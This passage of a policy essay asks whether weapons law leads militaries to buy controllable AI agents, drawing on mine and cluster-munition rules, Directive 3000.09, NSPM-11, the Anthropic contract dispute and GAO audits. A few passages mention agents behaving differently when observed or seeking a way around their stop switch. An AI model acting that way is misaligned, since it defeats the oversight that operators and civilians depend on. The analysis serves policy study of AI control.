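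A ministry could refuse to buy the agent until the company hands over its records, and a large customer might succeed. Or the reviewer could approve the agent for use within outside limits that the military can check itself. Lawyers who are short of time, expertise and data have good reason to do this. The limits protect civilians if they hold, and requiring them creates demand for containment. But the supplier then has much less reason to make the agent's own behaviour more predictable, because approval no longer depends on it.

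## Mines and cluster munitions as tests of whether law creates demand

A sea mine keeps working after the ship that laid it has left, and a simple one will sink a ferry as readily as a battleship. Governments have been trying since 1907 to make such weapons harmless once nobody controls them. Their efforts are the closest historical test of the fifth premise, that militaries respond to legal limits by buying weapons they can control. The limits came from treaties and Pentagon policy, not from weapons reviews, but they required features that a reviewer might also require of an AI agent, such as an expiry time and a safe state after losing contact.

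### Mines adrift

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907, reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, allowed a navy to lay an unanchored contact mine only if the mine became harmless within an hour after the person who laid it lost control of it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo had to become harmless when it missed. Another article required states whose mines could not yet meet these rules to convert them as soon as possible, so the drafters were deliberately asking for new engineering.

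In principle, navies gave up little by following the rules. A mine that has broken loose no longer guards anything, and Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that drifting mines also endanger the ships of the state that laid them. But the legal duty was weak. The convention applied only if every state in a war had joined it, and strictly speaking it has not applied in any war since. Germany had opposed the one-hour limit and offered to give up unanchored mines altogether for five years, but too few governments accepted.

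*Peril from Drifting Mines*, a 1917 newspaper article, cites official figures that 918 mines had washed up on the Dutch coast by early 1916. The Dutch identified 484 as British, 175 as German and 58 as French, and could not identify the other 201. As neutrals, they did not say how many were still live, so the figures show how often mines came loose but not how often navies complied. *The Floating Death*, a partisan article from 1919, claims that Allied mines and stray torpedoes became harmless, or were at least designed to. That qualification concedes that some may not have worked as designed. There is even less evidence about torpedoes than about mines.

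Goldrick, in *Anti-access for Sea Control*, a history of British minelaying, dismisses the rule on broken moorings as unrealistic. Britain had neglected its mines before 1914, and those it laid in the English Channel dragged several miles within days, as their designers had expected. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, wrote that both world wars had shown the controls in the convention as a whole to be insufficient. According to the maritime history site Nauticapedia, many North Korean and Chinese mines broke loose after the Korean War without becoming safe, and some reached beaches in British Columbia.

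The Royal Navy did pay for one device that limited its mines, although the convention did not require it. Goldrick describes soluble plugs that were supposed to dissolve after 38 days and sink the mine. The navy wanted them because its own minefields were obstructing its ships. In 1917 the commander of a cruiser force complained that he could no longer get to the German coast. Military self-interest was enough to create demand for a timer. However, the plugs proved unreliable, and officers feared that an old British mine had sunk at least one British minelayer.

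A navy can also benefit from losing control of its mines. Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded* recounts reports that in 2026 Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz from small boats in the dark, kept no record of where they were, and let some drift. Iran then used the uncertainty to steer ships into corridors it controlled, where it planned to charge a toll of $2 million per vessel. In late June, Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) still listed mine clearance as a condition for fully reopening the strait.

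Lawyers have nevertheless drawn a broader principle from the convention. In *Beyond Hague VIII*, Letts (2014) writes that a state at war must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. A reviewer could apply this principle almost unchanged to a network agent that stops when it loses contact with its operator.

### A number that engineers could build to

In 1996 governments amended the landmine rules of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The technical annex to *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets limits for antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, typically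 a battery that runs flat. After 120 days, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still work.

An engineer can turn these limits directly into requirements for parts. If an army scatters 1,000 mines and the self-destruct mechanism fails in 100 of them, the most the annex allows, the batteries have to disable at least 99 of those. The limits are also practical to test, because testers can check the two mechanisms separately. That takes about 30 trials without a failure for the self-destruct mechanism and about 300 for the battery, compared with about 3,000 to show directly that fewer than one mine in 1,000 still works. Separate testing is sound only if whatever jams the self-destruct mechanism does not also stop the battery from running down. There is a good physical reason to expect this of a mine whose fuse needs electricity.

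The annex also let a state postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines it had already produced. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The protocol is looser for scattered anti-tank mines. It requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rate.

American forces already had self-destructing mines, and they scattered mines from aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before the amendment. The figures therefore do not prove that law created the product. US suppliers could already make what the protocol described, which probably made the rule easier for the United States to accept. The protocol put more pressure on states whose mines had no timers.

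The Pentagon later required more than the protocol does. The *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) requires every mine, including those laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days, and some within two hours or 48 hours. Officials told The Washington Times (2020) that an American antipersonnel mine had a six in one million chance of remaining active after its set period. Showing this by trials alone would require testing about 500,000 mines without a failure, so the figure is presumably based largely on calculations about the components. The Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* cites ordnance experts who say that such mines have high failure rates. A precise time limit makes this dispute easier to settle because both sides know they would have to count the mines still active after it expires.

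### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition releases dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and the ones that fail to explode can kill people for decades. In January 2001 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, set a goal for future bomblets to work at least 99% of the time, but he left existing stocks in service. In May 2008 more than a hundred governments agreed on a treaty banning most cluster munitions. The United States stayed out of the talks, and an American official said it preferred "technological fixes" to a ban.

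Three weeks later the Pentagon adopted a stricter policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024). After 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left less than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers. Until then, they needed a senior commander's approval to use munitions that didn't meet this standard. In December 2009, Congress barred exports of cluster munitions with a dud rate above 1% "across the range of intended operational environments".

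These rules quickly changed what the military bought. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets failed up to 5% of the time. Its replacement scatters metal fragments, which cannot explode later. The Army planned to buy 4,896 of the standard version in the 2024 budget year. The Air Force already had the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions use sensors to detect vehicles, and rated it within the 1% limit. But meeting a legal standard did not guarantee the CBU-105 a market. Its manufacturer, Textron, stopped making it in 2016, citing falling orders and difficulty getting political approval for exports.

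The old stockpile was a much larger problem than new purchases. The Pentagon estimated that more than 80% of its cluster munitions belonged to the Army's artillery, and officials said that in some cases they provided half of the available tactical firepower from artillery and rockets. Deputy defence secretary Patrick Shanahan cancelled the deadline on 30 November 2017, thirteen months before it was due to take effect. In his memorandum, he cited more capable adversaries and budgets that had "under-invested in replacement systems". Commanders may now use the old munitions in extreme situations until enough replacements arrive, with no date set. New purchases must still meet the 1% standard, but the policy now exempts munitions with "advanced features" that reduce the danger from duds.

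In July 2023 the Biden administration also used a power to set aside the export law's restrictions and began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ones. Russia had been using cluster munitions in Ukraine since the start of its invasion. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that the Pentagon had "moved ahead with cluster munitions".

Dud rates are also hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claim 2% to 5%, while people who clear battlefields often find 10% to 30%. Bomblets fail to explode more often when they are old, land in mud or catch in trees, so a weapon could meet the standard on a firm, dry test range and still leave many live bomblets in a wet field. American and British forces dropped or fired about two million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A 1% dud rate would leave 20,000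 of those unexploded, and a 30% rate would leave 600,000.

### Landmines in 2025 and 2026

On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded a Biden-era policy that had barred American forces from using antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. The Pentagon (Department of War, 2025) removed all general geographic limits and let senior regional commanders authorise mines. But it kept the rule that every mine must self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up in case that fails. It also told the services they could buy systems that soldiers switch on and off remotely, "where feasible and affordable".

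The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counted seven versions of American landmine policy since 1996. The limits on where forces could use mines changed again in 2020, 2022 and 2025, while the requirement for a timer survived. One likely reason is that an order can be withdrawn quickly, but a timer is already inside the mine, and removing it would cost money and gain commanders little. If so, a safeguard that reviewers get engineers to build into an AI agent should outlast a condition written into its operating instructions.

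A mine with a self-destruct timer remains dangerous until the timer runs out. In March 2026, photographs from a village near Shiraz, in southern Iran, appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines, which aircraft scatter from dispensers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026) reports that four munitions experts identified them and that Iranian state media said at least one person had died. The US military command for the region declined to comment. The average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres. Each mine reacts to the magnetic field of a large vehicle and destroys itself after some hours or days, but it can also explode when a civilian picks it up. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) reports that the dispenser normally carries 72 anti-tank mines and 22 antipersonnel mines, though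 the military may have removed the antipersonnel mines.

The stricter 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all antipersonnel mines, with or without timers. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have moved to leave it, with most withdrawals due between December 2025 and February 2026, according to an updated brief by FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and Poland has discussed stockpiling up to a million. Ukraine says it has suspended its membership, although the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* notes that the treaty does not provide for suspension or allow a state to withdraw during an armed conflict.

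All five European states still belong to Amended Protocol II, so any antipersonnel mines they scatter from a distance must have timers. Mines that soldiers lay by hand don't need timers if the area is fenced and guarded, and a border with Russia has plenty of room for such areas. The law therefore still creates demand for timers in scattered mines, but lets governments use fences and guards instead when mines are laid by hand.

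### Four conditions for law to create demand

These cases differ in ways that could explain their results: whether anyone could measure compliance, whether a compliant product existed, how much military effect states lost by complying, and whether rivals accepted the same limit.

| Rule | Measurable? | Compliant product? | Military cost | Did rivals comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mines harmless when adrift (1907) | In principle; hard to check at sea | Often unreliable | Low | Unevenly | Patchy compliance |
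| Self-destructing landmines (1996) | Yes | Yes, in the United States | Low | Not all | The US kept and tightened the standard |
| 1% dud rate (2008) | On a test range; disputed in the field | For some weapons | High for old stocks | Russia did not | New purchases changed; the deadline fell |
| Ban on antipersonnel mines (1997) | Yes | Only different kinds of weapon | High for states bordering Russia | Russia never joined | Five states moved to leave |

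Four cases are too few to separate the effects of the conditions reliably, but the burden on the military seems to matter more than rivals' behaviour. The United States kept the timers on its mines although other armies went on using mines without them. It gave up the 1% deadline when compliance meant losing much of its artillery's firepower before replacements were ready. It did so even though compliance was measurable and everyone knew that the old bomblets failed the test.

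If AI agents follow the same pattern, militaries will steadily want limits that are cheap and easy to check, such as access that expires at a set time, a fixed list of machines, and a log that the agent cannot alter. Commanders may want most of these anyway, as the Royal Navy wanted its dissolving plugs. The clearest sign of the law's influence would be a military paying for a safeguard that its commanders had not requested, or keeping one that they wanted to remove.

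Demand for reliable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions looks much weaker. The law sets no error rate for AI, although a ministry could write one into a contract, as the Pentagon did for bomblets without any treaty requiring it. If no supplier could meet that rate by the deadline, and an enemy was already fielding agents with no such limit, the history of the 1% rule suggests that officials would extend the deadline rather than give up the agents. They might still keep the standard for later purchases, which would give researchers a target and a customer. But that helps only if someone funds the research in the meantime, and by Shanahan's account the Pentagon had not done enough of this for cluster munitions.

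### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can easily be given an expiry time, as when Stuxnet's developers set a date for their worm to stop spreading. Timers are also simple to check, since testers can set out 300 mines, wait, and count those still live. Unlike a mine's timer, an agent may behave differently depending on its task and whether it is being observed, so a clean result on 300 tasks is much weaker evidence of how it will behave on the next one.

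Mines and agents also differ in how reliable their back-up safeguards are. A flat battery disables a mine independently of any fault in its self-destruct mechanism, so testers can multiply the two failure rates. With an agent, one fault may defeat both safeguards. An agent that disregards an instruction to stay inside a network may also look for a way around the switch that is supposed to stop it. A buyer who multiplied the failure rates of an agent's two safeguards could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

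In another respect, agents should be easier to regulate than bomblets. An army cannot replace the fuses in millions of bomblets without opening the shells, and the cost of replacing old stock was a major reason the 1% rule was defeated. An army could install a safer model in a fleet of drones overnight, if the drones' computers could run it. Its existing stock would then be a poor excuse for delay, though it would first need evidence that the new model was safer.

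## United States policy on autonomous weapons since 2012

American weapons reviews rest on the Pentagon's own directives and not on a treaty, so a defence secretary could in principle relax the requirement by signing a revised directive. In 2012 the Pentagon added a second check for weapons that choose their own targets. Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to have certain features, and senior officials must approve many of the weapons before the armed forces can develop or field them. The United States spends more on its military than any other country, so its policy is an important test of the fifth premise, that militaries respond to legal limits by buying control.

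### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was the first major update of the policy, according to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision had dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference, because the new text defines an operator as a person.

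A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So a drone with orders to attack any tank in a marked area is autonomous, even though a weapons reviewer would welcome its limits on target type and area.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may no longer be attacking the group that the operator chose, and the directive does not settle whether they are still semi-autonomous.

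A weapon's category also depends on how a military uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A drone used that way is semi-autonomous, even if it could operate autonomously, and it avoids the most demanding part of the directive. An army can therefore comply by having a person approve each attack, without paying anyone to make the drone choose targets more reliably on its own.

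The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that attacks an enemy's network, although the Air Force's lawyers would still review the agent under their own rules. It probably does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer either. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify agents that plan operations and carry them out in several steps.

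### Finish on time, or stop and ask

An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in a valley within 40 minutes. If the drone is still searching when the time runs out, it can disarm itself or request more time from its operator. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it cannot send that request and must disarm.

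The directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander could send a drone to hunt across a whole province for a week and still comply with this rule, provided the drone stopped at the province's border and at the end of the week. The legal review and the commander's own duties under the law of war address whether such a mission would endanger too many civilians.

The design must also resist tampering, let operators see what the weapon is doing, and let them switch its functions on and off. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate", and the United States has defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

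These rules in effect require weapons to be controllable and limited in scope, but humanitarian law is only one reason for them. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders did not intend to attack. These include unlawful harm to civilians, but also a drone firing on American troops, which the military would want to prevent even if the law did not require weapons reviews.

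The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible risk. It also specifies no error rate, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Pentagon has therefore assigned someone to choose the threshold that the law leaves open. A published threshold would give suppliers a target comparable to the 1% dud rate for cluster munitions.

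### Testing and changes to the software

Testers must try autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Changes made after the first round of operational tests need testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon's chief tester can order separate trials of each one.

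This procedure suits a missile better than an AI agent. A missile might be on standby, searching, locked on or disarmed, and engineers can tabulate which state can follow which. An agent built on a language model has no such short list of states, because its next step can depend on everything it has read during the task. Testers could still list the tools it may use and check what it does with each, but this would cover its permissions more thoroughly than its behaviour.

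Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requires the weapon itself to be controllable, which a fence or a fuel limit does not. But every correction produces a version that earlier tests did not cover.

The directive requires a new approval when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. Someone still has to decide what counts as a substantial difference. An update that enables a drone to recognise tanks covered in tyres changes the algorithm and responds to a new countermeasure, so it could need a new approval. The test is stricter than the Air Force's exception for minor changes to cyber tools, which depends on a tool's intended effects.

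### The senior review

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must approve fielding.

At the first stage, some of the Pentagon's most senior officials check that the design allows for human judgement, follows the time-and-area rule and accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target. They also check that developers have a plan for realistic tests. At the second stage, they look at the test results, the operators' training and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in service. Lawyers must complete a preliminary review before the first decision and a full review before the second. A developer who ignores the lawyers therefore risks losing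 the officials' approval, which gives legal advice more weight than it would have alone.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
- Supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may choose only objects as targets.
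- Supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, again by attacking only objects.
- Systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does.

An interceptor like Iron Dome, which a crew can override, would probably fall into the second group. Exempt weapons still need the ordinary legal review and testing. The acquisition rules should also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and field commanders may not use it in other ways without the senior approval. Even so, the exemptions reward a supplier for leaving the choice of targets to a person or for building a defensive system that a person supervises, but not for building an autonomous weapon that makes unusually few mistakes.

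The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, including its six signatures, in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who conduct the review may ask for the waiver. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. On paper, the directive's testing rules and its separate requirement for a legal review still apply.

### How much the review has restrained the Pentagon

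The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish how many weapons officials have reviewed, refused or exempted, or how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted. Outsiders have to infer this from what American forces use. In July 2026 Just Security knew of no report that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. The absence of such reports is equally consistent with a strict review that few weapons pass and with a review that hardly anyone has used because developers kept an operator in the decision or worked in secret.

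Some officers believed the policy was stricter than it was. In February 2021 a colonel responsible for counter-drone weapon requirements said existing policy obliged the military to keep a human in the decision to fire. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". The Army made a similar mistake with the MatchKing bullet, which it at first kept out of combat although no lawyer had forbidden it. If the people who write requirements think the rules ban autonomous weapons, they will not order reliable ones.

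The 2023 revision reduced some of this confusion by adding a flow chart and a working group to advise developers. Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the publication that the revision was meant as "a green light to commanders and project managers", though it might look like an extra layer of regulation. By his account, the Pentagon was using the procedure partly to make autonomous weapons easier to buy. That aim is consistent with the fifth premise, since a clear approval route can persuade a cautious buyer to order a weapon with the required controls.

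### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) suggests the order implied that the Pentagon would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

The order led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to change the company's contract to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States, but Anthropic refused. Liang writes that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

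The dispute is some evidence against the argument that militaries will pay for limits on AI, because a supplier offered a model with two limits and the world's largest military customer demanded their removal. But those limits restricted what the customer could do with the model. A commander can reject such limits and still want a rule that stops an agent from leaving its assigned network, because that rule restricts the agent and not the commander's own choices.

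The distinction is less clear in the software. A company can write its limit into a contract, in which case the model itself may do whatever the user asks, or it can train the model to refuse. If the model then refused an officer's lawful order, the officer would see a loss of control, while the company would see a model behaving as its developers intended.

"Any lawful use" also makes the law more important, because once a supplier has no say, a model's military uses depend on the law and the government's own policies. American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so a weapon that passed its legal and senior reviews would presumably be a lawful use. Weapons review could not replace the part of Anthropic's contract that covers mass surveillance, however strictly lawyers applied it, because surveillance raises questions about privacy and constitutional rights that a weapons reviewer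 would normally never see.

### Memorandum 11 and who holds the controls

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Government agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability here means that people can monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. Steerability is "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Robustness includes performing well outside the conditions a system was built for.

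These definitions require more than containment, since an agent confined to three servers may still ignore its instructions there. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on these qualities, subject to available funds. It justifies the demand for them by citing mission needs, the protection of troops, the chain of command and constitutional rights. It requires AI to operate lawfully, but it does not mention the rule against indiscriminate weapons or the legal review of weapons. The memorandum is the best official evidence that the United States wants well-behaved agents, but it gives little support to the idea that weapons law created this demand.

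The same passage requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The last requirement could help weapons reviewers. If the government must approve every material change, it can repeat the tests before the new version reaches a unit. A reviewer could also use the rule to keep a model unchanged between reviews, or to make the supplier explain what it has altered.

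Because of the ban on disabling a system, a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could warn the military but could not switch the model off. The military would have to understand the warning, trust it and act on it, perhaps in the middle of an operation. The ban is safer than a remote switch if the main danger is that the company, or an enemy who has broken into it, cuts off an army in battle, but less safe if the main danger is a fault that only the developer can recognise.

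Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions lasting up to a year. The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That aim is not explicit in the text, but a supplier that had watched the dispute with Anthropic could reasonably expect officials to interpret it that way.

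Between January and June, the administration sought to shift control over AI from the companies that make it to the government. Neither document settles how strictly the Pentagon will check its own commanders and programme managers. That depends a good deal on the rewrite of Directive 3000.09, which the memorandum ordered by 3 September. The new version had to be consistent with the chain of command and the memorandum's policies, and the Pentagon has to review it every year. In late July the update was still pending. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised text by early December 2026, though it could have issued one without making it public.

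American landmines kept their self-destruct timers through several changes of policy, probably because commanders gave up little by having them. The ability to stop a drone should likewise survive a rewrite of the autonomous weapons policy, because operators want it themselves. An administration in a hurry has more reason to cut the senior review, which takes up officials' time before each weapon enters development and again before fielding.

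### The case for moving faster

The memorandum argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and left the government dependent on single suppliers. It says rivals meanwhile kept fielding AI and autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. On this view, delay leaves troops without tools that could protect them and commanders with less precise weapons that may kill more civilians.

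Russia's V2U drone gives the argument some support. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. It can reportedly find and attack targets while its radio is jammed. An army whose drones need an operator's approval for every strike will lose many of them to jammers. However, Directive 3000.09 does not require constant contact, so an approved American drone could keep attacking under jamming as long as it stayed within the time and area its commander intended. The delay comes from the approvals and tests beforehand, and the memorandum gives no figures for how long those take.

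The administration also has a democratic argument against control by suppliers. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces through civilian and military leaders answerable for their decisions. An AI company that can forbid a lawful operation, or switch off a system during one, shares in military command without being elected or answerable in the same way. This argument is strong where Congress and the courts have set clear limits, but weaker for autonomous weapons, because the main American limits on them are policies that the executive branch wrote and can rewrite.

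The memorandum still requires agencies to test and validate AI systems, and it gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for doing so. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a second aim alongside speed, which is to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation. Weapons reviewers share this second aim, because a model that an enemy can manipulate is not controllable.

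### The case against haste

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite. Gallego (2026) credited Directive 3000.09 with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow operators to stop them and resist manipulation. He doubted that anyone could properly analyse changes to these safeguards in 90 days and warned that weakening them could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians in countries that host American bases.

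His letter also describes a strategic danger. The United States needs other governments' permission to use bases and airspace abroad, and one accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host to withdraw it. An enemy could therefore gain more by deceiving an American drone than by shooting it down. If the enemy tricked the drone into attacking a village in an allied country, the United States might lose the use of an air base there.

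Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow recommendations from decision-support systems. He also asked whether allies knew when autonomous weapons were on or crossing their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June.

The civil liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum gives "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy while pushing agencies to adapt their policies and contracts for faster deployment. The memorandum promises that commanders will remain accountable, but that only partly answers the criticism, because accountability after an unlawful attack requires records and investigators and cannot help the people already killed.

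Gallego argues mostly from military advantage. He mentions harm to civilians, but he does not cite Article 36 or the ban on indiscriminate weapons, and his reasons for caution would apply even if neither existed. Critics and supporters of the memorandum both say they want AI that does what commanders intend. They disagree about how much evidence the Pentagon should have before it relies on such a system, and how long it should wait for that evidence.

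### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the Pentagon's own safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy so that people will adopt them faster. The programme applies to all kinds of AI, including target recognition and AI agents. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI, and its officials thought the true number was probably higher.

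GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | Four of ten said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |
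| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes; four said no |

The four projects with no matching requirements matter most because suppliers build what their contracts specify. A principle that never becomes a requirement creates no demand, however widely the Pentagon publicizes it. Continuous monitoring also matters because a reviewer who approves an AI system on certain conditions relies on someone noticing when those conditions no longer hold.

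As GAO cautioned, the ten projects cannot represent the whole department. The guidelines are also separate from weapons reviews, and some of the projects may not have involved weapons. GAO ran its survey between June and August 2025, before Hegseth's "any lawful use" order and the president's memorandum, so neither could have caused these gaps.

The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026, the Pentagon's records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan as unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give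 the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had not carried them out when the report appeared.

Hegseth's January strategy had meanwhile redefined the programme, which began with ethical principles for the military's own conduct. According to GAO, Responsible AI now means using models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses.

### A command for autonomous weapons

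On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

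A single headquarters could make controls easier to impose by writing one standard for recall signals, logs and tests, which would give suppliers a large market for products that met it. But the command's approved mission is to build cheap drones quickly and in large numbers, and its mission statement includes nothing about testing or legal review. If the Pentagon judges a commander by the number of drones delivered, the commander will have little reason to delay an order while testers look for rare failures, unless the rules require it or the failures endanger American troops.

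### What Congress might require

Congress could make some of these controls harder for the Pentagon to discard. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the senior review into law. Weapons would need operator supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. They would also have to send adequate monitoring data to their controllers and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, near misses and unintended behaviour in one place.

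*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision Senator Mark Kelly contributed to the draft defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The draft would also prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. However, Liang notes that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

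The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating its directive, but leaves more of the detail to the department. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules. If Congress enacts only the House version, the executive branch will keep deciding how much review its own weapons need.

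The Senate draft would rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers, the office would have to examine fewer weapons, accept less evidence for each, or take longer. The administration has said it does not want testing to take longer.

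The draft's requirement to record how a weapon selected its targets is the part most likely to create demand that would not have come from commanders. Operators want to be able to stop a drone that is about to hit their own side. They have less reason to pay for a detailed account of why it targeted a lorry, which would be most useful to an investigator after an unlawful strike. For a weapon that uses a neural network, a supplier might satisfy the rule by saving the image and the classification. But the committee also wants records of the targeting "logic", and if officials took that word seriously, suppliers would need methods for explaining what the network had responded to.

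## Which other states review weapons, and what the United Nations talks would add

Congress can decide how carefully the Pentagon reviews its weapons, but not what other armies buy. The argument's first premise is that states either must review new weapons or do so voluntarily. More than 170 states have accepted the duty in Article 36, but only a few are publicly known to carry it out. Governments spent three years at the United Nations drafting common rules for autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed only to continue the talks.

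### How many states hold reviews

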